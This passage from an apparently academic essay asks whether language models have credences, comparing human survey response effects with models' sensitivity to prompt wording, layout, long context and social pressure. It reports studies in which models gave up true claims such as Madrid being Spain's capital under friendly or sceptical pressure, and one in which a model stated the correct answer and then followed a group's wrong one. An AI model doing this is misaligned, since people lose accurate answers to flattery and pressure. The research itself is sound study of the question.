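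Smolin and Wilder's 2026 results strengthen this case, because a single belief-like number predicted capable models' responses to 16 prompts. But the results may not satisfy Keeling and Street, who are asking about internal states that cause behaviour. Smolin and Wilder test only prediction, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs.

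Keeling and Street suggest that people's reports, like those of language models, scatter around a credence. This supports treating people and models alike when it comes to response instability, which is the scatter itself, but not response effects, in which context moves the centre of the scatter.

Keeling and Street treat the effects of wording as a problem for a method of measuring credences, not as evidence against the existence of credences. A model can assign different probabilities to "yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". They consider it arbitrary to read the model's credence from one of these prompts rather than the other.

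Hofweber and colleagues propose just such a rule, the Minimal Assent Connection. They fix the question as "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that affirm *p*, such as "yes" and "sure", and of all those that deny it. The model's credence is then

credence in *p* = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

The definition excludes evasive replies, just as the earlier calculation of token confidence excluded tokens other than "True" and "False". It does not guarantee that credences are coherent. A model could have a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and Hofweber and colleagues would call this a failure of rationality, not evidence that the model has no credences.

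Keeling and Street reject the same formula, partly because it ignores hedged replies, such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the claim. Suppose two models each affirm a claim with probability 0.3 and deny it with probability 0.1, but the first otherwise replies "probably" and the second "it is doubtful". The formula assigns both models a credence of 0.75, although the second expresses doubt with probability 0.6.

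Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges so that they can ask whether a model that replies "I am certain" really has a high credence. That question would be partly circular if such replies helped to determine the credence. The aim is sensible, but it doesn't show that the remaining replies give the right number.

The probability of saying "yes" also need not match the degree of confidence. Matta and colleagues note that a rational agent who loses one point for any wrong answer and nothing for a right one will give the answer it considers most probable. A person with a credence of 0.8 who answers this way says "yes" every time. If a language model had learned the same policy in training, its probability of assent would be close to 1 and the formula would overstate its credence. Hofweber and colleagues intend the formula only for beliefs that a model's answers reveal, and they acknowledge that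 it also fails for models that lie.

Fixing the question gives each model a single number for each claim, but the model's answers may vary as much as before in other contexts. We could similarly define Ines's credence as her answer to the direct question. It would then be 65%, but we would still need to explain why she answered 40% after the questions about beach holidays.

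## Where people and language models differ as respondents

The parity argument's fourth premise is that language models' reports depend on context in relevantly the same way as people's. A difference between people and models weakens this comparison only if it makes shifting answers stronger evidence that a model lacks credences than that a person does. Many differences just make either people or models easier to study.

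### Memory and later conduct

When an interviewer calls Ruth again on Friday, she may remember what she said on Monday and repeat it to seem consistent. A language model uses the same weights (the numbers set during training) in separate conversations, but it can't refer back to an earlier conversation unless a user or a memory feature copies something from it into the prompt.

To get independent answers from the same people, researchers have to wait until they have forgotten their first answers, and by then some will have changed their minds for good reasons. People who forgot every interview as soon as it ended would probably contradict themselves more often. If people are more consistent than models, memory alone may therefore explain part of the difference, which slightly strengthens the comparison.

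Memory also lets people act on what they have said. If Ines says that Lisbon is probably wetter than London, she may later pack a raincoat for Lisbon or be surprised by a dry month there. On several theories of belief discussed earlier, these reactions help determine her credence. When a model answers a single question and the conversation ends, it does nothing later that could support or contradict its answer.

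Researchers can partly make up for this by asking the model for decisions as well as probabilities, as Smolin and Wilder did. A person with severe amnesia can't remember today's answer tomorrow, but we wouldn't conclude that she has no degrees of confidence, because her lasting knowledge still guides what she says and does. A model's weights might play a similar role to that knowledge. The missing conduct makes a model's credence harder to identify and weakens the case for attributing one to a single short conversation, but it isn't evidence that the model has none.

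### One respondent or many

Most of the classic survey experiments split a sample so that each person answered under only one condition, so they don't show how many individuals were inconsistent. In the 1948 experiment, 37% of one group and 73% of the other said "yes" to the question about Communist reporters, so at least 36% of people would have answered differently in the other group. The share could have been as high as 90%, with 63% moving from "no" to "yes" and 27% moving the other way.

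Suppose a language model answers "yes" to the same question in 37% of conversations, and in 73% when the question about American reporters comes first. We could treat the model as a crowd with divided opinions, since it learned from text by many people, or as one respondent whose answer depends partly on chance, as Ruth's does.

A difference in statistical method helps to decide between these accounts. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked people and eleven open models to rate the same short descriptions of job applicants, prospective tenants and others. About 500 people took part in each of four tasks, and most rated eight descriptions. Each model rated every description 200 times with the scale's labels in their original order and 200 times with them reversed.

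One person's eight ratings are related, because someone who is harsh about one applicant is likely to be harsh about the next. Weeber and colleagues therefore grouped the human ratings by person when they calculated the uncertainty in their results. Each conversation with a model produced only one rating, so they grouped each model's ratings by description instead.

Suppose a model says "yes" to each of two closely related questions 60% of the time. In a human sample where the same 60% of people favour both, 60% say "yes" twice. If we pair the model's answers from separate conversations, only 36% of the pairs will be "yes" twice, because the draws are independent. The model might get closer to 60% if it answered both questions in one conversation, but perhaps only because it could see its first answer.

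A single model is therefore more like one respondent who forgets earlier answers than like a sample of the public. Kang's model, whose answers were mostly near-deterministic, also lacked the spread of opinion that a sample would have. A 36-point shift in a survey is thus a different kind of quantity from a 36-point shift in one model's probabilities. Panels are the better human comparison. They also show inconsistency, so the parity argument still holds, but split samples support it much less than they seemed to.

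Like split-sample surveys, some experiments on models show an overall shift but not how each respondent changed. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one of two options from 4.3% to 68.8%. Each version received 1,640 responses from several model families. The share could have risen because every model became more likely to choose that option, or because some switched completely while others didn't change.

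### Wording, labels and layout

When a questionnaire changes people's answers, the cause is usually something that could affect how they interpret the question. The question about American reporters brings up fairness, and a scale from −5 to +5 suggests two opposites. The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that framing effects have replicated well, while many priming effects, in which barely noticeable cues seemed to change people's judgments, have not. If so, trivial cues influence people less than earlier studies suggested.

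Language models can respond to prompt changes that don't affect meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" and the spacing and punctuation around them. In one extreme case, these changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by 76 percentage points. Across more than 50 tasks and several models, the gap between the best and worst formats averaged about 10 points. For GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points.

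Later work attributes much of this variation to the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and format. Standard scoring methods compare the probabilities of the answer options or look for an exact phrase, so they can miss a correct answer worded another way. With a standard method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the replies were correct.

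However, average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 300 questions, and the 12 templates produced either all right or all wrong answers for only 73% of them. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Even a low rate of change per template can lead to figures like these. If each template independently altered the result on 2.6% of questions, the results for about 73% would be unchanged across all 12. *FramingQA* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which open models with moderate average accuracy answered almost no questions correctly under every framing and phrasing.

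Other recent results show that layout still matters, but more for some models than others. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) finds sharp differences between four models across 140,000 responses, largely because some formats produced answers that the scoring software could not read. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the more capable model was less sensitive to format but still affected by it. Wording can matter more than layout. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45 points apart, and models trained to follow instructions still do worse when an instruction is phrased in an unfamiliar way.

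Sensitivity to layout weakens the comparison more than the differences in memory do. An earlier question can remind Ines of dry days in Portugal, which might reasonably lower her credence, but capital letters can't remind her of anything relevant. Because layout has no bearing on the subject, though, its effect is also easier to explain as an error in reporting a credence than as a change in the credence itself. A voter who marks the wrong candidate because the boxes on the ballot are badly aligned has not changed her preference. We can treat a small effect of layout on a model's answers in the same way. If layout affected the answers as much as evidence does, we would have little reason to think they expressed credences. Some older models came close to that on some tasks, while newer results suggest that more capable models are further from it.

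Models also respond to features that bear on meaning. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) told 18 open models false things, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. They counted a model as accepting the claim if it then said both that London was the capital and that Paris was not. Claims that cited an authority were especially effective. Claims with "might be" were not, which is reasonable because a speaker who says "might" is claiming less. Emotional appeals also worked well, though it is harder to defend models responding to those. Larger models generally accepted fewer of the false claims. Du and colleagues did not test people, but their results fit the comparison with human framing effects better than the formatting results do.

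Irrelevant stories are an intermediate case. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short story before a moral choice, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average. Neutral and pleasant stories also reduced it, so part of the effect came simply from adding text. GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four models, showed no significant change in several of the tests. Shaw and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful, but they note that critics dispute the validity of such experiments. People may therefore be no more swayed by a foul smell than GPT-4.1 was.

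### Seeing both versions

People can sometimes correct an inconsistency when they see it. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky proposed that the better people understand a principle of rational choice, the more likely they are to follow it. Stanovich and West (1999) tested this idea in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making* by checking whether more reflective people and people with higher cognitive ability more often made the choices that such principles require, and by giving people arguments for and against those choices.

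Correcting an answer is relevant to credences because the person treats both of her answers as responses to one question. If she sees that "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome for 600 people and changes one of her choices, she accepts that at least one choice was a mistake.

Thinking harder about a single version of a problem does not seem to prevent framing effects. In the first experiment in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, participants saw only one version of each problem, and framing effects were just as common among those who had to justify their choices and among those who generally enjoy thinking. When the same people answer both versions, those who enjoy thinking are more likely to notice that the problems are related and to reconcile their answers, though the effect does not always disappear. Some of this consistency may be shallow, since people who read both versions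 together tend to stay close to the one they read first.

There is less evidence for models. *DeFrame* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for framing to make models' answers fairer and more consistent. Zhang and colleagues also made models' advice more consistent, by rewriting the probabilities in a standard form, but the researchers themselves had recognised that the versions were equivalent and removed the difference. A test closer to the human one would show a model both versions with its own answers and ask whether it would change either answer.

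A model might change an answer only because the question implied that it should. Researchers could check for this by adapting Stanovich and West's use of arguments on both sides. In some conversations, they could give the model a good argument that the two versions are equivalent, and in others, a bad argument that they differ. If the model understands the principle, only the good argument should change its answers. Researchers could then test whether the correction carries over to a new pair of versions in the same conversation. The correction would not carry over to a separate conversation without further training, whereas a person may remember the lesson.

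If models failed this test, the comparison with people would be weaker, because we would lack one of the better reasons to think that a model's conflicting answers concern a single question. But failure would not rule the comparison out, because many people also fail to reconcile their answers.

### Long conversations and long books

A long conversation or a book adds much more to a model's context than an earlier question or a change of wording does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their opinions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. In some tasks, two models debated moral dilemmas or whether to answer a potentially unsafe request for ten rounds. In the others, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing or researching a political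 topic online.

Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which an action implied an opinion. For instance, a model that had supported a ban on single-use plastics might have to choose between plastic and reusable utensils. The table shows how often each model's stated opinion and action changed.

| Model | Debate: opinion | Debate: action | Reading: opinion | Reading: action | Research: opinion | Research: action |
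|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |

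When the other model set out to persuade GPT-5 with facts, the share of changed opinions rose to 72.7%.

The main results have no baseline for how often a model changes its answer when simply asked twice. For the political questions, the research task provides a rough one. GPT-5's stated opinions changed only 1.7% of the time after research, so chance alone probably changes them rarely, and most of the 13.5% that changed after reading likely reflects a real effect. Its actions changed about 10% of the time after either task. In all six models, actions changed at most about 5 percentage points more often after reading than after research, so many of these changes could be ordinary variation in how the model chooses an action.

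Geng and colleagues argue that the reading effect does not depend mainly on information about the topic. When they removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each topic, Grok 4 still changed its opinion 90% of the time after conservative texts, the same as with the full texts. After progressive texts, the figure fell from 70% to 53%. These figures are much higher than those in the table because this test used only ten topics. When Grok 4 read only the 200 most relevant sentences, it changed its opinion 90% of the time after conservative texts and 73% after progressive ones. Either part of the text alone produced most or all of the original effect, so the experiment doesn't show that relevant information was unimportant. Each percentage is also based on only about 30 comparisons.

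These shifts differ from those in the survey experiments because the added context contains arguments. A person who changes her mind after ten rounds of debate may be responding sensibly to the arguments, and so may a model. The results therefore do little to weaken the comparison, but the experiment included no people, so we can't say whether 54.7% is unusually high.

People and language models differ in how long the change lasts. Geng and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards and did not study persistence. But reading the book does not alter the model's weights, so the book has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include it, whereas a person can't unread a book. If we attribute the new opinion to anything, it should be to the model together with that text, which Smolin and Wilder call an instance.

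### Pressure on firm beliefs

People's answers may shift on public spending or the rainfall in Lisbon, but we don't expect them to shift on whether 2 + 2 = 4. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models would maintain five such claims, including that evolution is true and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The user's messages contained no evidence against the claims. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others got the model to admit that its convictions were only statistical products of its training, then asked how it could be sure of anything.

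All eight models from October 2025 endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment, usually within three to eight turns. Newer models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often resisted the appeals to friendship but gave in to the sceptical arguments.

Sokol and colleagues counted in a way that makes the result sound stronger than it is. They ran each 20-turn conversation five times, and a single lapse was enough to show that a model could give way. A model that gave way in just 2% of its answers, independently each time, would have an 87% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers. Answers within a conversation are not independent, but the calculation shows that even models that rarely give way could produce the result "every model gave way". They also counted suspending judgment as giving way, though it is a smaller concession than saying that the Earth is flat.

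Sokol and colleagues did not test people, but they predict that people given the same script would more often keep the belief while admitting that they could not answer the argument. They note that no model did this at the point where it gave up the belief, but that is true almost by definition, because a model that kept the belief would not have counted as giving it up.

If a matched study confirmed the prediction, it would weaken the comparison for firm beliefs. The survey evidence shows that people can have credences while giving unstable answers about opinions and estimates, but not that they can have a credence near 1 in the answer to a sum and abandon it because a stranger asks them to be vulnerable. But social pressure can make people say things they don't believe, so a model's denial that the Earth is round might be a false report too.

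### Imitating the experiments

Solomon Asch's conformity experiment is the standard demonstration of social pressure. A participant says which of three lines matches another in length, after several actors have given the same wrong answer. People go along with the group about a third of the time. Language models are trained on text about this experiment and many others like it, so a model could produce the same result by imitation, without anything like the process that produces it in people.

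*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this by giving the line task to three open models with and without the name of the experiment. Without the name, none of them followed the group in more than 1% of trials. With it, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83.3% of trials, often stating the correct answer before giving the wrong one, while the two Llama models still almost never followed the group. When the task used invented strings of symbols instead of lines, gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 39.2% of trials.

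The phrase "conformity experiment" in the prompt may have acted as an instruction by hinting at what to do, as Bose acknowledges. Another version gives better evidence of imitation. Its prompt named the experiment and also described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then followed the group in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols. A general tendency to agree would not explain such a large difference between the textbook lines and the symbols.

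Other effects in the same study look less like imitation. In an anchoring experiment, an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates toward it. The number had no effect on gpt-oss-120B for questions the model could already answer. When the quantity was invented, the number almost entirely determined the model's estimates, which could be reasonable because no other information was available. Bose tested only this model on tasks other than the Asch task, so the results show that biases that look similar can have different causes, but not how common each cause is.

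*CogBias* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' framing effects are comparable to people's, and that training models to follow instructions sometimes enlarges them. A model could have learned the expected answers to famous experiments, such as the disease problem, from textbooks, but that can't explain the framing effects that Zhang and colleagues found with new scenarios. A model might still have learned from ordinary human writing that people treat losses as worse than gains.

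Models also do not copy people faithfully. In Weeber and colleagues' experiments, people from Germany felt more distant from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries, while some models rated people from Syria more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Weeber and colleagues attribute such reversals to later training that teaches models to avoid prejudice. Earlier work by Tjuatja and colleagues also found that models generally did not reproduce human response effects. Similar answers are therefore weak evidence that models and people share a process, and differences may reflect what developers rewarded in training.

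This is a strong objection to inferring from human-like inconsistency that models have human-like credences. It is weaker against the parity argument, whose conclusion is more modest. An actor who plays an indecisive character may have firm opinions of her own, and her lines are not evidence that she lacks them. Likewise, if models are imitating people's inconsistency, their shifting answers tell us little about whether they have credences.

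But similar answers are not enough to establish the fourth premise. Defenders who interpret it as a claim about similar causes need a context effect that models could not have read about. Researchers could first test models on a new kind of question, publish the predicted shift for people, and only then run the human experiment. If people shifted in the same direction on the same questions, the models could not have copied the result, though they might still have learned the habits of language behind it.
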